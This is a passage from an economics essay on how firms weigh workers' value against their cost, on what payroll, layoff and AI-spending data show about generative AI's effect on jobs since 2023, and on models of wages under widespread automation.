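Shops make the opposite error, because staff are an obvious cost and their effect on sales is hard to see. Retailers usually staff stores in proportion to expected revenue, according to *Setting Retail Staffing Levels* (Fisher, Gallino and Netessine, 2021). The researchers instead estimated what extra staff were worth in each store by comparing sales on days when it happened to have more or fewer staff than planned. After a trial in a few stores, a large specialist retailer adopted their method in 168 stores for six months. Revenue rose by 4.5 per cent and annual profit by nearly $7.4 million, or about $44,000 a store. Extra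 staff helped most in stores with high potential demand, competitors nearby and an experienced manager.

Knowledge at Wharton reports that an earlier study by two of the same researchers found that an extra $1 of payroll was associated with $4 to $28 of extra sales, depending on the store. If the retailer keeps 20 cents of each dollar of sales after paying for the goods, $28 of sales leaves $5.60, well above the extra $1 of payroll, but $4 leaves only 80 cents, so the store would be right not to hire.

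### What managers gain from the decision

Managers don't always want what is most profitable for the firm. *Cost Centers Versus Profit Centers* notes that the pay and prestige of a cost centre's manager may depend on the size of the department, especially in public bodies and non-profit organisations. Such a manager will try to justify a bigger budget. If new software would make a fifth of the staff unnecessary, the manager has a reason to delay it or to find those people other work, even if that work adds little value.

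A bonus for saving money can lead a manager to cut too much. If the head of support receives 5 per cent of any saving, they earn $30,000 by dismissing ten agents, even though the company loses $100,000. Similarly, a profit-centre manager who is paid on credited revenue gains by claiming credit for customers who would have bought anyway.

Investors judge a company's top executives. In early 2026 the payments company Block announced that it would cut its staff from 10,000 to 6,000, and its shares rose 24 per cent (Tunguz, 2026, *Could you operate your company with half the people?*). Its revenue was growing by 12 per cent a year. Block's chief executive, Jack Dorsey, predicted that most companies would make similar changes within a year. Investors may have been right that Block would be more profitable with fewer people. But they could work out the saving in pay immediately, while any loss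 of customers or slower product development would take much longer to appear.

A blog post by ManageEngine, which sells software for IT departments, argues that investors read a layoff attributed to AI as a sign of ambition, and one attributed to weak demand or excessive hiring as an admission of failure. In the same post, Jason Schloetzer of Georgetown University says that executives often blame AI when they need to free up cash to invest in it, and that investors treat lower spending as higher profit whatever the reason. In that case, a department may lose people because its payroll is large, even if AI can't do its work.

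### Where the label is a good guide

The cost-centre label predicts job losses best when the work is standard, the firm can measure it and nothing else depends on who does it. Suppose a payroll office has four clerks who cost $60,000 each and produce 24,000 payslips a year, or $10 a payslip. An outside supplier charges $4 for equally accurate ones. The firm saves $144,000 a year by switching, and its sales stay the same. Because the two options differ only in cost, a budget that records only cost leads to the right decision.

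Programming fits these conditions poorly, and it can be a cost centre at one firm and a profit centre at another. A programmer who joined the bank JP Morgan in 2011 wrote in The Pragmatic Engineer that traders' opinions counted for far more in performance reviews than anything to do with engineering. At Cloudflare, an internet infrastructure company, engineers build the products that the chief executive describes to investors.

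Even at companies whose product is software, being classed as a cost centre or a profit centre doesn't determine what happens to programmers. In 2026 Meta laid off about 10 per cent of its engineers and moved another 20 to 30 per cent of its infrastructure and product engineers to labelling data for AI training, according to The Pragmatic Engineer's *The Pulse*. Morale fell and a series of embarrassing failures followed. In one, anyone could take over an Instagram account by asking an AI bot to change the account's email address. The newsletter blames the cuts and reassignments, although the timing alone can't prove that. Meanwhile, software engineers made up 55 per cent of hiring at the largest technology companies, up from 46 per cent in 2019, according to figures from the investment firm SignalFire cited by Channel Dive.

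Selling is the hardest case for McKenzie's rule, because it brings in revenue directly and software already does some of it. At the time of its experiments, eBay managed more than 100 million search terms with algorithms that were updated daily. If a salesperson who costs $100,000 a year brings in $500,000 of margin, and software could win the same customers for $20,000, the firm gains $80,000 by switching. It keeps the $500,000 either way, just as the furniture workshop kept its margin whether a joiner or a machine made the tables.

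The $500,000 does give the salesperson some protection while the firm is unsure how well the software works. If the software lost more than 16 per cent of the margin, the firm would lose more than the $80,000 it saved. A payroll clerk lacks this protection, which may be why the rule that nobody outsources profit centres has seemed reliable. The salesperson's protection weakens as firms learn what the software can do.

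Compliance work, such as ensuring that a company obeys EU data protection law, is a cost centre that a firm can't do without. Suppose a company earns $20 million of margin a year in Europe and employs five people, at $150,000 each, to keep its products legal there. Closing the department would save $750,000 a year but lose the $20 million. If software let two people do the same work, the company would save $450,000 a year by dismissing the other three. The law requires someone to do the work, but the firm needs only as many people as the cheapest acceptable method takes.

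Cutting the staff from five to two is safe only if the remaining two make no more mistakes than the five did. If a third person lowered the yearly chance of a $10 million fine from 3 per cent to 1 per cent, they would save the company an average of $200,000 a year and cost $150,000. The accounts would show their salary but not the fines they prevented.

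## What firms have done to jobs since 2023

A firm that weighs what each worker adds against what they cost should react to generative AI in predictable ways. Companies have been buying it since about 2023, long enough to check four predictions:

- Firms should stop hiring before they start firing, because giving a vacancy to AI saves the cost of dismissing anyone.
- Standard work that is easy to check should go first, because mistakes in it are cheap to find.
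- Firms with room to sell more should keep their staff or add to it, because they can earn money from the extra output.
- Support departments should shrink before departments that earn revenue, because answering tickets faster doesn't bring in more tickets.

Checking them is difficult because other things besides AI changed too. The US Federal Reserve began raising interest rates steeply in March 2022, eight months before OpenAI released ChatGPT. Many companies had also hired more people than they needed during the pandemic, and remote work had spread. These changes affected many of the same office jobs that AI can help with.

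### The layoffs companies blame on AI

*Goldman crunches the layoff math* (Lichtenberg, 2026) reports that Goldman Sachs economists counted 208,000 layoffs that companies attributed to AI between May 2023 and October 2026, or about 5,000 a month. The count includes a job only if the company announced a layoff and named AI as the reason, so it misses jobs that firms never advertised and teams that shrank as people left. In June, Goldman's model put the net loss at about 11,000 jobs a month in the industries AI affects. This estimate is less certain than a count, but it covers the losses the count misses.

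Challenger, Gray & Christmas, a firm that helps laid-off workers find new jobs, keeps a similar tally of the job cuts US employers announce. Blumenfeld (2026), in *Challenger Report*, gives the totals to the end of November, and CFi.CN's *11月AI裁员暴增16倍 非科技企业重组潮来临* (2026) gives the latest number of cuts that employers blamed on AI.

| Period in 2026 | Job cuts announced | Cuts blamed on AI | AI's share |
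|---|---|---|---|
| May | 97,006 | 38,579 | 40% |
| October | 43,994 | 1,265 | 3% |
| November | 75,321 | 20,992 | 28% |
| January to November | 692,510 | 142,393 | 21% |

Challenger has attributed 214,218 job cuts to AI since it began counting them separately in 2023. Without November, the total is about 193,000, close to Goldman's 208,000. Both counts depend on the reasons employers give, so their similarity doesn't confirm that AI caused the cuts.

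The monthly figures vary too much to be measuring what AI can do. They fell 97 per cent between May and October, although the technology did not get worse. A few large announcements can dominate a month, and some concern cuts planned for years ahead. Procter & Gamble, the consumer goods company, said in November that it would cut its product-supply workforce by 20 to 30 per cent by 2030. Employers in Ohio, where it is based, announced 15,790 cuts that month, up from 1,380 a year earlier. If most of those were Procter & Gamble's, November's surge came largely from one company's plan for the next four years.

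Employers announced 160 per cent more AI-related job cuts in the first 11 months of 2026 than in the same period of 2025, while all announced cuts fell by 41 per cent. Much of that fall came from government, whose announced cuts dropped from nearly 300,000 to under 24,000. Excluding government, the total fell by almost a quarter. Either AI was displacing more people while other causes of job cuts faded, or employers were attributing to AI cuts they would have made anyway.

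### Other reasons for the same cuts

Brookings, a Washington research institute, points out that managers who are regularly asked how they will use AI to save money have an incentive to credit it for job cuts they made for other reasons, such as over-hiring during the pandemic.

Some people in the technology industry agree. SIEPR's *What is really happening to jobs?*, a review of the evidence by Stanford economists, cites press reports in which OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, accuses tech companies of "AI-washing" their layoffs. The investor Marc Andreessen says companies that are 75 per cent overstaffed are using AI as an excuse. Both men profit from AI and would rather the public not link it to unemployment, so their scepticism is not neutral either.

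Block is the best-known case in which AI's role in layoffs is disputed. Its chief executive, Jack Dorsey, cited AI as the reason for laying off 40 per cent of the staff, according to Big Technology's *Heavy AI Adoption Linked To More Hiring, Not Layoffs, New Data Shows*. Block had 3,835 full-time employees in 2019, according to its annual report, so even after the cut to 6,000 it was more than 50 per cent larger than before the pandemic. That fits over-hiring, though Block was also selling much more than in 2019. AI and over-hiring can both be true explanations, since an overstaffed company gains more from any excuse to reorganise.

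Higher interest rates can also eliminate jobs that AI hasn't affected. Suppose an engineer costs $225,000 a year, and the software they write in that year earns a margin of $80,000 in each of the following three years. At an interest rate of 1 per cent, those earnings are worth about $235,000 today, so employing the engineer is profitable. At 6 per cent they are worth about $214,000, so the firm would lose money by employing them. A repair technician, whose work earns the firm money the same week, would hardly be affected. Rising rates therefore reduce employment most in jobs whose work pays off slowly, such as software development, which is also highly exposed to AI.

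A firm may also cut staff to pay for AI. Andy Challenger of Challenger, Gray & Christmas said in April, in remarks that Lichtenberg quotes, that whether or not AI is replacing the jobs, the money for them is going to AI. Suppose a market analyst adds $130,000 of margin a year and costs $100,000. A firm that can borrow freely keeps the analyst. A firm with limited cash will dismiss the analyst if spending the $100,000 on AI elsewhere in the business would bring in $150,000, even though the analyst passes the hiring test and no machine can do the work.

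These causes affect the work differently. When a firm actually automates jobs, machines do the work. When it corrects over-hiring, it loses work it didn't need. When it cuts jobs to fund investment, it loses work that was worth having. A layoff announcement doesn't reveal which of these happened. Human Resources Director's *AI blamed for 112,713 job cuts* (2026) quotes Elena Magrini, an economist at the labour-data company Lightcast, who says the data show no replacement of workers en masse. To find out what AI has done, researchers have to look at whom firms employ.

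### Hiring slowed, but dismissals didn't rise

The most detailed evidence comes from Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen (2026), in *Canaries in the Coal Mine?*. They used records from ADP, which runs payrolls for other companies, to follow the same firms every month from January 2021 to June 2026. The sample contains 3.5 to 5 million full-time workers. They sorted occupations into five equal groups by exposure to AI, using Eloundou and colleagues' scores, and compared how employment changed across the groups after ChatGPT's release in November 2022.

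There was no widespread loss of jobs in the sample. Employment rose by about 6 per cent overall and by 4 per cent in the most exposed occupations. But among workers aged 22 to 25, employment fell by about 11 per cent in the two most exposed groups of occupations and rose by about 10 per cent in the other three. For every 100 young people who held exposed jobs in 2022, 89 did in 2026. There would have been 110 if those jobs had grown as fast as the less exposed ones. This shortfall is 19 per cent, up from 15 per cent in the data for July 2025. Older workers had no comparable gap. The number of workers aged 35 to 49 in the most exposed occupations rose by about 10 per cent.

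Since 2022, firms have hired fewer people of every age, and fewer have left. Among young workers, the hiring rate fell further in exposed occupations than in others. The rate at which they left their jobs fell at least as much in exposed occupations as in others, so young workers weren't losing their jobs more often.

A small cut in hiring can produce this. Suppose a firm has 100 junior analysts, and each year 30 per cent of them resign, win promotion or become too old to count as young. It normally hires 30 replacements. If it hires 26 a year instead, it will have 96 analysts after one year and about 90 after four. Because it has dismissed no one, the decline will not appear in layoff counts.

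Other evidence also suggests that firms cut back on hiring before they lay off staff. In research cited by SIEPR, human resources executives said AI's effect was clearest where firms merged roles or avoided hiring. Firms also cut spending on freelancers, whom they can drop without severance, before there was any sign of mass dismissals. One partial exception is research, mentioned by Brynjolfsson and colleagues, that found signs of more layoffs among college-educated workers in California whose jobs are exposed to AI.

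The size of the gap is much more certain than whether AI caused it. Brynjolfsson and colleagues describe their findings as early indicators, not causal estimates. To check several rival explanations, they compared the youngest workers in the most exposed fifth of occupations with those in the least exposed fifth, in firms they could follow from 2018.

| Occupations compared on | Employment gap, ages 22–25 |
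|---|---|
| Exposure to AI only | −18 points |
| AI, allowing for sensitivity to interest rates | −18 points |
| AI, allowing for remote work | −15 points |
| AI, allowing for the share of workers with degrees | −9 points |
| AI, allowing for all three | −8 points |

Interest rates explain almost none of the gap, which kept widening long after rates had peaked. Education explains about half. The last estimate is too uncertain to distinguish from zero. This could mean that the job market for graduates is weak for reasons unrelated to AI, or that AI hurts new graduates in particular because it is good at the textbook knowledge they bring. A similar gap in jobs that don't require a degree supports the AI explanation but doesn't settle the matter.

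The early part of the hiring slowdown probably had causes other than AI, but AI is a more plausible cause of what followed. SIEPR cites two studies in which hiring in exposed occupations began to fall after interest rates rose but before ChatGPT existed, and AI in 2022 was too weak to replace many people. SIEPR also notes that when Brynjolfsson and colleagues added further controls in an earlier version of their paper, the decline among young workers only became notable in 2024. By then the models were far better and many more firms used them.

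The gap is also smaller in national surveys than in ADP's records, which contain few tiny firms and only companies that survived the whole period. SIEPR finds that since 2022 unemployment has risen slightly less among the workers most exposed to AI (0.77 percentage points) than among the least exposed (0.85). This need not contradict the ADP records, because unemployment figures assign people to an occupation by their last job, so a graduate who never got a first job as a programmer doesn't count as an unemployed programmer. Unemployment among recent graduates rose by 1.6 percentage points in three years, to 5.6 per cent in early 2026.

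Layoffs caused by AI may come later, in a recession. Lichtenberg (2026), in *AI could displace one in 11 workers, Goldman says*, reports that firms have historically saved their automation layoffs for downturns, according to the Goldman economist Joseph Briggs. The economics of labour hoarding may explain this. The repair firm kept a loss-making technician through a slump because a replacement would have cost $15,000 when business recovered. If software can do the technician's work by then, the firm won't need a replacement and has no reason to bear the losses. A recession would therefore test firms' demand for workers more severely than the years since 2023 have.

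### Which work went first

If firms automate standard work first, the losses should appear in jobs where people hand whole tasks to AI. Brynjolfsson and colleagues tested this with the Anthropic Economic Index, which uses conversations with the AI model Claude to estimate how people in each occupation use it. The index separates conversations where the user delegates a task from those where the user works on it with the model, for example by asking for feedback on a draft.

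Employment of 22- to 25-year-olds fell by about 10 percentage points for each standard deviation increase in delegation to AI (a standard deviation measures how much occupations typically differ). The effect shrank steadily with age. Working together with AI showed no such decline, and among workers aged 41 to 49, each standard deviation increase in it was associated with a gain of about 2.4 points. The results held when the researchers accounted for the total use of Claude in each occupation. Young workers also lost ground in occupations that depend on codified knowledge, which can be written down and taught from a book, while experienced workers did better in occupations that depend on practice.

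Goldman's researchers see AI reducing employment in marketing, graphic design, customer service and some technology jobs. Graphic design seems out of place in a list of standard work because each logo is different, but a client can judge a logo at a glance. This is a reason to think that AI's effect on jobs depends more on how easily the work can be checked than on how routine it is. Procter & Gamble's plan concerns factories and supply, where firms were automating standard work long before generative AI.

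SIEPR reports that employment in coding-heavy occupations has grown more slowly but is still growing, and that over the past year job adverts for software developers rose faster than those for other occupations. The position of the youngest developers has nevertheless worsened. The overall growth is surprising because much code is easy to check by running tests, so one would expect programmers to be among the first to lose their jobs. One explanation is that when code is quicker to produce, firms need more people to review and release it, which was the bottleneck at the software company where each reviewer had twice as many pull requests to handle.

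These studies measure how people use one company's model, and Claude itself sorts the conversations into types. None of them measures how hard an occupation's output is to check. People in an occupation may delegate a lot because checking is easy, because errors don't matter much, or because workers are careless.

### Firms that spend heavily on AI

*A New Look at AI's Impact on Jobs* (Kharazian, Simon and Stevens, 2026) examines whether the firms that buy AI are the ones that stop hiring, which studies of occupations can't show. It matches payments to AI companies, recorded by the expense-management company Ramp, with employment histories that the data company Revelio Labs builds from online professional profiles. The sample has 21,559 US firms and runs to February 2026.

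In the study, a firm counted as having adopted AI once it had spent at least $100 a month on it for three months in a row. Heavy spenders were the third of adopters that spent the most per employee in those months. They paid $33.67 a month per employee on average, and the rest paid $2.78.

Over the two years after adopting AI, heavy spenders employed 10.2 per cent more people than they would have if they had grown like similar firms that hadn't yet adopted it. Their entry-level staff grew by 12 per cent, whereas the payroll data suggest that employment fell among young people in exposed jobs. Light spenders showed no significant change (−0.6 per cent).

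Firms that are already growing adopt AI more. In the year before adoption, the typical heavy spender had grown by 8.9 per cent and the typical light spender by 5.4 per cent, while firms that never adopted had grown by 1.6 per cent. Kharazian and colleagues therefore compared each adopter only with firms that would adopt later and spend about as heavily. This removes much of the bias from earlier growth but can't remove all of it, because a firm may buy AI in the month it wins a large contract or raises money from investors, when it would have hired anyway. In three of the 11 pre-adoption months the study checked, heavy spenders' headcount already differed from the comparison group's, a sign that the match was imperfect.

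The heavy spenders are also unusual firms. They had 27 employees on average, against 193 for light spenders, and almost two-thirds were in technology, finance or professional services. At a firm of 27, a 10 per cent gain is fewer than three people. All 1,664 heavy spenders together employed about 44,000 people, roughly 2 per cent of the workers in the sample, so a strong result for them is weak evidence about most employees. The study also excludes any month in which a firm had fewer than five staff or had largely stopped using Ramp, so firms that collapsed after adopting AI drop out of the calculation.

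The researchers work for Ramp and Revelio, but their design improves on studies that guess at adoption from job titles. It also rules out the claim that heavy AI spending always leads a firm to cut staff. Revelio's profiles probably cover the young, small technology firms in the heavy-spending group well, though they may miss people who don't keep a profile.

The payroll and spending studies conflict less than they seem to. ADP's sample leans towards large, established companies, and a large company with steady sales has less room to grow than a start-up of 27 people. If AI's effect on employment depended on demand, one would expect junior hiring to fall at the large company and rise at the start-up. Neither study measured demand, however, so this explanation is a guess.

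Surveys of managers have found little effect from AI so far. In Census Bureau data cited by SIEPR, only 5 per cent of firms report any effect on employment, with as many reporting gains as losses. Among executives surveyed by the Federal Reserve Bank of Atlanta, 80 per cent said AI hadn't yet changed their headcount or productivity. This may reflect how little most firms use it. In a recent McKinsey survey described by SIEPR, most businesses were still experimenting or running pilots, and only a few large companies had gone further. Estimates of adoption range from a quarter of workplaces in the Census survey to 78 per cent of firms in the Atlanta one, largely because the Census survey counts every workplace equally, while the Atlanta survey gives large employers more weight.

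Executives expect AI to raise productivity by 2.25 per cent over the next three years and reduce headcount by 1.2 per cent, the Atlanta Fed (2026) reports. In the translation agency's formula, those figures give an elasticity of demand of about 0.46, so on average managers expect to use less than half of the gain to sell more and the rest to employ fewer people. Their forecast may be wrong, as forecasts of AI have often been, but it shows that few of them expect to be heavy spenders with fast-growing sales.

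Block dismissed 4,000 employees rather than keeping them to sell more, although its gross profit (revenue minus direct costs) was growing by about 17 per cent a year. Growth alone doesn't protect jobs, because a profit-seeking firm still dismisses people who add less margin than they cost, as Dorsey evidently thought these employees did.

### Support staff and sales staff

Salesforce, which sells software for managing customers, has used AI to save money in support and to seek more revenue in sales. Its chief executive, Marc Benioff, said on a podcast in 2025 that AI agents had allowed the company to cut its support staff from 9,000 to about 5,000. He also said AI agents were now following up more than 100 million sales enquiries that the company had never had enough people to call back.

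Salesforce cut some of the 4,000 posts without dismissing anyone. It told reporters that it no longer needed to replace support engineers who left, and that it had moved hundreds of people into sales, professional services and other customer-facing work. Outsiders can't tell how many of the rest resigned and how many lost their jobs. Salesforce also sells the AI agents in question, so its claims about the jobs they replaced also serve as advertising.

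Klarna, a Swedish company that lets shoppers pay in instalments, went further and then partly reversed its policy. In early 2024 it announced that an AI assistant was handling two-thirds of its customer service chats, the work of 700 full-time agents. It had also stopped hiring, and its staff shrank as people left. In May 2025 its chief executive, Sebastian Siemiatkowski, told Bloomberg that the company had given too much weight to cost and that the quality of service had suffered. Klarna kept the AI assistant but began recruiting people again so that customers could always reach a human.

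The Commonwealth Bank of Australia announced a smaller cut in 2025, saying a voice bot had made 45 customer service jobs unnecessary. It reversed the decision within weeks and apologised after the staff's union challenged it. The union said that calls were rising and that the bank was paying overtime to answer them. The bank admitted it hadn't properly considered everything relevant to the decision.

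Rehiring doesn't always mean that the original cut was a mistake. The support company that replaced five of its ten agents spent $300,000 on dismissals and integration and saved $250,000 a year, enough to break even in 14 months. Suppose that after a year it finds the service too poor and rehires two agents, at a cost of $15,000 each to recruit and train. Its yearly saving falls to $130,000, and it breaks even after about 19 months instead. Keeping those two agents from the start would have been better, but from then on the company is still ahead of where it would have been with all ten. If it had rehired all five after a year, it would have lost money overall.

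The figures below, from Kharazian and colleagues, show how each department's staff changed after adoption, compared with firms that adopted later.

| Department | Heavy AI spenders | Light AI spenders |
|---|---|---|
| Sales | +10% | −0.5% |
| Administration | +8% | 0% |
| Engineering | +7% | 0% |
| Customer service | +6% | −2% |
| Marketing | +6% | +1% |
| Finance | +5% | −1% |
| Operations | +2% | 0% |

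The gains in marketing and finance are weakly significant, and those in operations and the whole right-hand column are too small to distinguish from zero. Among heavy spenders, sales grew faster than customer service, as predicted, but the difference is about as large as its uncertainty. Customer service also grew, as did administration, the department that best fits the popular idea of a cost centre.

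The results for light spenders, which employ about 95 per cent of the workers at the adopting firms in this comparison, provide a little more support. Customer service's share of their staff fell by a statistically significant 0.27 percentage points, or about half a job at a firm of 193 people.

Marketing counts against the prediction, because it exists to bring in revenue yet is on Goldman's list of shrinking occupations. In November, Inland News Today's *November layoffs highest in years, report says* (2026) quoted Andy Challenger as saying that consumer goods makers and insurers, not just technology companies, were now citing AI for job cuts. Neither observation shows whether the cuts fell on support or on sales. Companies seldom publish their headcount by department, so most of the evidence comes from cases that executives chose to talk about.

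### Verdicts

| Prediction | Verdict | What could change it |
|---|---|---|
| Hiring stops before firing starts | Supported, though how much of the slowdown AI caused is disputed | A recession in which firms dismiss exposed workers in large numbers |
| Standard, checkable work goes first | Mixed: supported for work that people delegate to AI, untested for ease of checking | A measure of how long each occupation's output takes to check |
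| Firms with room to sell more keep or add staff | Mixed: true of small, heavy spenders, which were already growing | A study that compares adopters facing strong and weak demand |
| Support shrinks before revenue-earning departments | Mixed: company cases fit, but the data by department barely do | Headcounts by department from large employers before and after adoption |

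## What happens when every firm applies the same test

The hiring test takes the wage and customers' money to spend as given. That is reasonable for one furniture workshop, which is too small to affect what joiners earn elsewhere or how much money its customers have. When every firm automates at once, both can change. Displaced workers compete for the remaining jobs, which makes people cheaper to hire. They also have less to spend, which can lower the margin that other workers add.

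### Wages after displacement

In an invented town, 1,000 people earn $20 an hour. Of these, 400 make furniture and 600 care for the elderly. Families pay for the most urgent care first, so every 100 extra carers lower the wage in care work by $2.50. Then a machine that can make furniture becomes available. The town buys as much furniture as before, and people can easily switch between the two jobs.

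| Machine's hourly cost | Wage | People making furniture | People in care |
|---|---|---|---|
| $25 | $20 | 400 | 600 |
| $15 | $15 | 200 | 800 |
| $5 | $10 | 0 | 1,000 |

When the machine costs $15, furniture makers lose their jobs and move into care until the wage there falls to $15. A person then costs no more than the machine, so the workshops hire some people again. Everyone has a job, but at three-quarters of the old pay. The wage can't fall further, because firms would replace machines with people at anything less than $15.

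When the machine costs $5, everyone can still find work, but only at $10 an hour. Suppose nobody works for less than $12.50, because benefits pay nearly as much, because $10 doesn't cover food and rent, or because the law sets a minimum wage. Care employers then hire 900 people, and the other 100 are out of work because they could get furniture jobs only by working for $5. Falling wages therefore restore full employment only if the lowest pay people will work for is no higher than either the machine's cost or the wage at which the remaining work would employ everyone.

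Lower prices can prevent much of this fall in pay. The $5 machine cuts the cost of making the furniture from $8,000 an hour to $2,000. If customers spend the $6,000 they save on care, and the machines' owners spend their $2,000 on it too, spending on care rises from $12,000 to $20,000. That pays 1,000 carers $20 an hour, and furniture is cheaper as well. If none of the money goes to care, the wage is $10. Most disagreements about AI and wages concern how much of the saving people will spend on human labour.

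### A smaller share of a larger output

Workers can earn more while receiving a smaller part of what the economy produces, because

average wage = labour's share of output × output per hour.

If output is $100 an hour and workers receive 60 per cent of it, they earn $60 an hour. If automation cuts their share to 55 per cent, their wage rises when output is above about $109 an hour and falls when it is below that.

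Fornaro and Wolf (2026), in *Macroeconomic Policies for AI*, model an economy in which machines do some tasks and people do the rest. Their equations give a condition for the wage to rise. While the stock of machines is fixed, automating a few more tasks raises it only if

person's cost of doing the task ÷ machine's cost > e^(1 ÷ labour's share),

where e is about 2.72. At a labour share of 60 per cent, a person must cost at least 5.3 times as much as the machine. Suppose people cost about three times as much, and firms go from automating 40 per cent of tasks to 45 per cent. The wage falls by nearly 4 per cent at first, because the same machines are now spread over more tasks and more people compete for fewer. If owners then build enough machines to bring their cost back to its old level, the wage ends up 11 per cent higher than before.

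The economists Anton Korinek and Donghyun Suh call this a race between automation and capital accumulation in a paper whose abstract appears in Marginal Revolution's *Scenarios for the Transition to AGI* (2024). If automation is slow enough, there is always enough work for people and wages may rise forever.

Autor and Kausik (2026) argue in *Resolving the automation paradox* that rich countries are still in the range where more automation raises average pay. They prove that, in a competitive economy where doubling all inputs doubles output, the labour share that gives the highest wage depends only on the amount of capital per worker. They estimate that labour's share is above that level in the United States and 11 other industrialised countries. They also estimate that the fall in labour's share accounted for about 16 per cent of American real wage growth between 1954 and 2019, and that a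 slight rise in labour's share in the other countries from 1995 held wages back.

These estimates are much weaker than the theorem. They depend on the logarithm of capital per hour worked, which Autor and Kausik measure in dollars or euros. Measuring it in thousands of dollars would change the logarithm, and so the estimates, even though the economy was the same. The estimates also rely on the assumption that labour's share falls because of new technology or more capital. If it falls because firms gain market power or take workers' rents, Autor and Kausik expect wages to fall too. The average wage can also rise while many people's pay drops, and the output that isn't paid to workers goes to whoever owns the capital.

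### What a person's time is worth when computing is scarce

AI could become better than people at every task and still leave them paid work, because a firm can't use the same computing for two jobs at once. Suppose a unit of computing earns $100 an hour in its best use, and replacing a worker takes 0.2 units. The firm gives up $20 an hour by replacing the worker, so it would pay the worker up to $20 an hour, even if the electricity for the AI costs only a few cents. If computing becomes abundant and a unit earns only $10 an hour, the firm would pay the same worker at most $2 an hour.

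Economists call this *comparative advantage*: people keep the work in which the machine's lead is smallest. Economic Forces' *We don't need to just make up fantasy stories* (2026), a newsletter post, gives the example of an AI that is 100 times better than people at coding and 10 times better at care. To do an hour's worth of human care, the AI gives up ten hours' worth of human coding, while a person gives up only one, so people have the comparative advantage in care. The post concludes that people will always have a comparative advantage in something, though their wages may fall. If an hour of the AI's coding sells for $1,000, a person's hour of care is worth up to $100. If computing becomes so plentiful that another hour of AI coding sells for $50, the person's hour is worth up to $5.

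In *We Won't be Missed*, Restrepo (2025) asks where this process ends. Restrepo assumes that people develop *artificial general intelligence* (AGI), defined as the ability to do all economically valuable work with a finite amount of computing, and that computing then grows without limit. Restrepo divides work into *bottleneck* and *supplementary* work. Bottleneck work, such as producing energy or food, must increase for the economy to keep growing, unless its price rises without limit. The economy can keep growing with a fixed amount of supplementary work, which may include crafts, hospitality and live performance.

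If people alone did some of the bottleneck work, that work would hold back everything else as computing grew, so firms would eventually use computing for all of it. Comparative advantage doesn't prevent this. When a huge country trades with a tiny one, the huge country often makes both goods, and its costs set the prices the tiny one receives. Workers are in the position of the tiny country, and their wage becomes

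wage = what a unit of computing adds to output × units needed to do the worker's work.

In supplementary work that firms leave to people, wages can't exceed this figure, since firms would automate the work if it paid more. The value of a unit of computing falls for a time and then levels off above zero, because once AI can do all the essential work, more computing always produces more output. Wages therefore stop growing but don't fall to zero, while output keeps growing, so labour's share of output tends to zero.

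By Restrepo's figures, a human brain performs an estimated 10^16 to 10^18 calculations a second, and all the computers in the economy recently performed about 10^21, equal to between 1,000 and 100,000 brains. In the long run, computing could reach 10^54 calculations a second, and the capacity of 8 billion brains would be negligible by comparison. The comparison is only a rough guide to wages, because AI may need much more or much less computing than a brain to do the same job.

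### Whether workers as a group gain

Restrepo also makes the more hopeful argument that workers' total pay after AGI must be at least as high as it was before any automation. Suppose 1 per cent of workers moved to a region without AI and produced things in the old way. Each would earn the old average wage, so if firms in the AI economy paid less than that on average, workers would do better to leave. This minimum applies only to average pay, so someone with the wrong skills can still end up earning $2 an hour.

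The argument assumes that the region without AI has everything it needs. If production also takes land, energy or minerals, the region has to buy them at prices set by the AI economy. Restrepo accepts this, and shows that the combined income from wages and such resources would still rise. But a worker who owns none of these resources might not gain. Thompson, Lashkari and Maghzian (2025) add in *Discussion*, their reply to Restrepo, that the argument starts from an economy with no automation, so moving from today's partly automated economy to a fully automated one might not benefit workers.

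Automation can cut pay suddenly or gradually, depending on whether researchers discover the AI method after or before computing becomes cheap enough for firms to use it. Suppose a skilled worker earns $60 an hour because only people can do one essential task, and the AI method will need 0.2 units of computing to match the worker. If researchers discover the method when a unit costs $100 an hour, the worker's pay drops at once to $20. If they discover it while computing is still too expensive, firms start using it when a unit falls to $300 an hour. AI and the worker then both cost $60 an hour, so pay declines gradually as computing gets cheaper.

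Thompson and colleagues doubt that computing will grow as fast as Restrepo assumes. Microprocessors improved by 52 per cent a year between 1994 and 2003 but by only 4 per cent a year between 2015 and 2018. Scarce computing would keep people's time valuable for longer. However, better algorithms lower wages just as more computing does, because they reduce the computing needed to replace a person. If replacing the worker took 0.02 units of computing instead of 0.2, the worker would be worth $2 even with computing at $100. According to the same reply, algorithms for language models became 22,000 times more efficient between 2014 and 2023, while chips became 45 times more efficient.

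### Work that only people can do

The conclusion that labour's share tends to zero assumes that AI can do every essential task. Autor summarises work by Jones and Tonetti (2025) in which some tasks always need a person and other tasks are poor substitutes for them. Output then has a limit, however productive AI becomes at the other tasks. The earlier formula for unlimited code gives this limit, with the other tasks' share of all costs in place of θ.

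Software makes up about 2 per cent of the US economy. If the elasticity of substitution between tasks is a half, unlimited free software would raise output by only about 2 per cent. If AI did half of all work for free, output would only double, and people would still have to do the other half. Their work would then limit output, so labour's share of income would tend to 100 per cent, the opposite of Restrepo's result.

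Much therefore depends on whether any essential task will always need a person. Thompson and colleagues suggest sport, since people watch athletes for human struggle and achievement, which a machine can't supply. Restrepo answers this kind of objection with the example of therapy. A patient might prefer a human therapist to an equally good AI, but would perhaps give up that preference for an AI that knew them perfectly, was always available and combined the skills of the world's best therapists. This reply works better for therapy than for sport, because a patient mainly wants to get well, while a football fan wants to see people play. But the economy can easily grow without more football, so football is supplementary work by Restrepo's definition. To overturn the result, people would have to spend a lasting share of their growing incomes on things they value because a person made or did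 them.

Serôdio, in *Even superhuman AI may not replace jobs*, argues instead from the reasons firms exist. In early industrial England, merchants paid weavers by the piece to work at home. They could specify a price per yard but not how to judge the fibre or train a new worker, and factories took over partly because they could handle what contracts left out. Coase's point about work that a firm can't describe in advance still applies, and employers and workers rely on trust because neither knows everything about the other. Serôdio argues that greater intelligence doesn't create trust, so firms could keep employing people even if AI does each task more cheaply.

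This is a better explanation of why people work inside firms than of why firms will need them. A firm needs a worker's trust because only the worker knows how much effort they are making, a problem that disappears when software does the work. Serôdio's argument about speed is stronger. Factories took about 40 years to gain much from electricity because owners had to redesign them around it, and replacing employment would mean redesigning nearly every firm.

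### The AI layoff trap

Workers are also customers. Hemenway Falk and Tsoukalas (2026) argue in *The AI Layoff Trap* that competing firms automate too much, lowering even their own profits, because each ignores most of the spending its layoffs eliminate.

In their model, an industry has N identical firms. A worker costs $30 an hour and AI does the same work for $9, so a firm saves $21 for each hour of work it automates. The displaced worker recovers 30 per cent of the lost pay through a new job or benefits, and workers spend half their income on the industry's products. The industry therefore loses sales of

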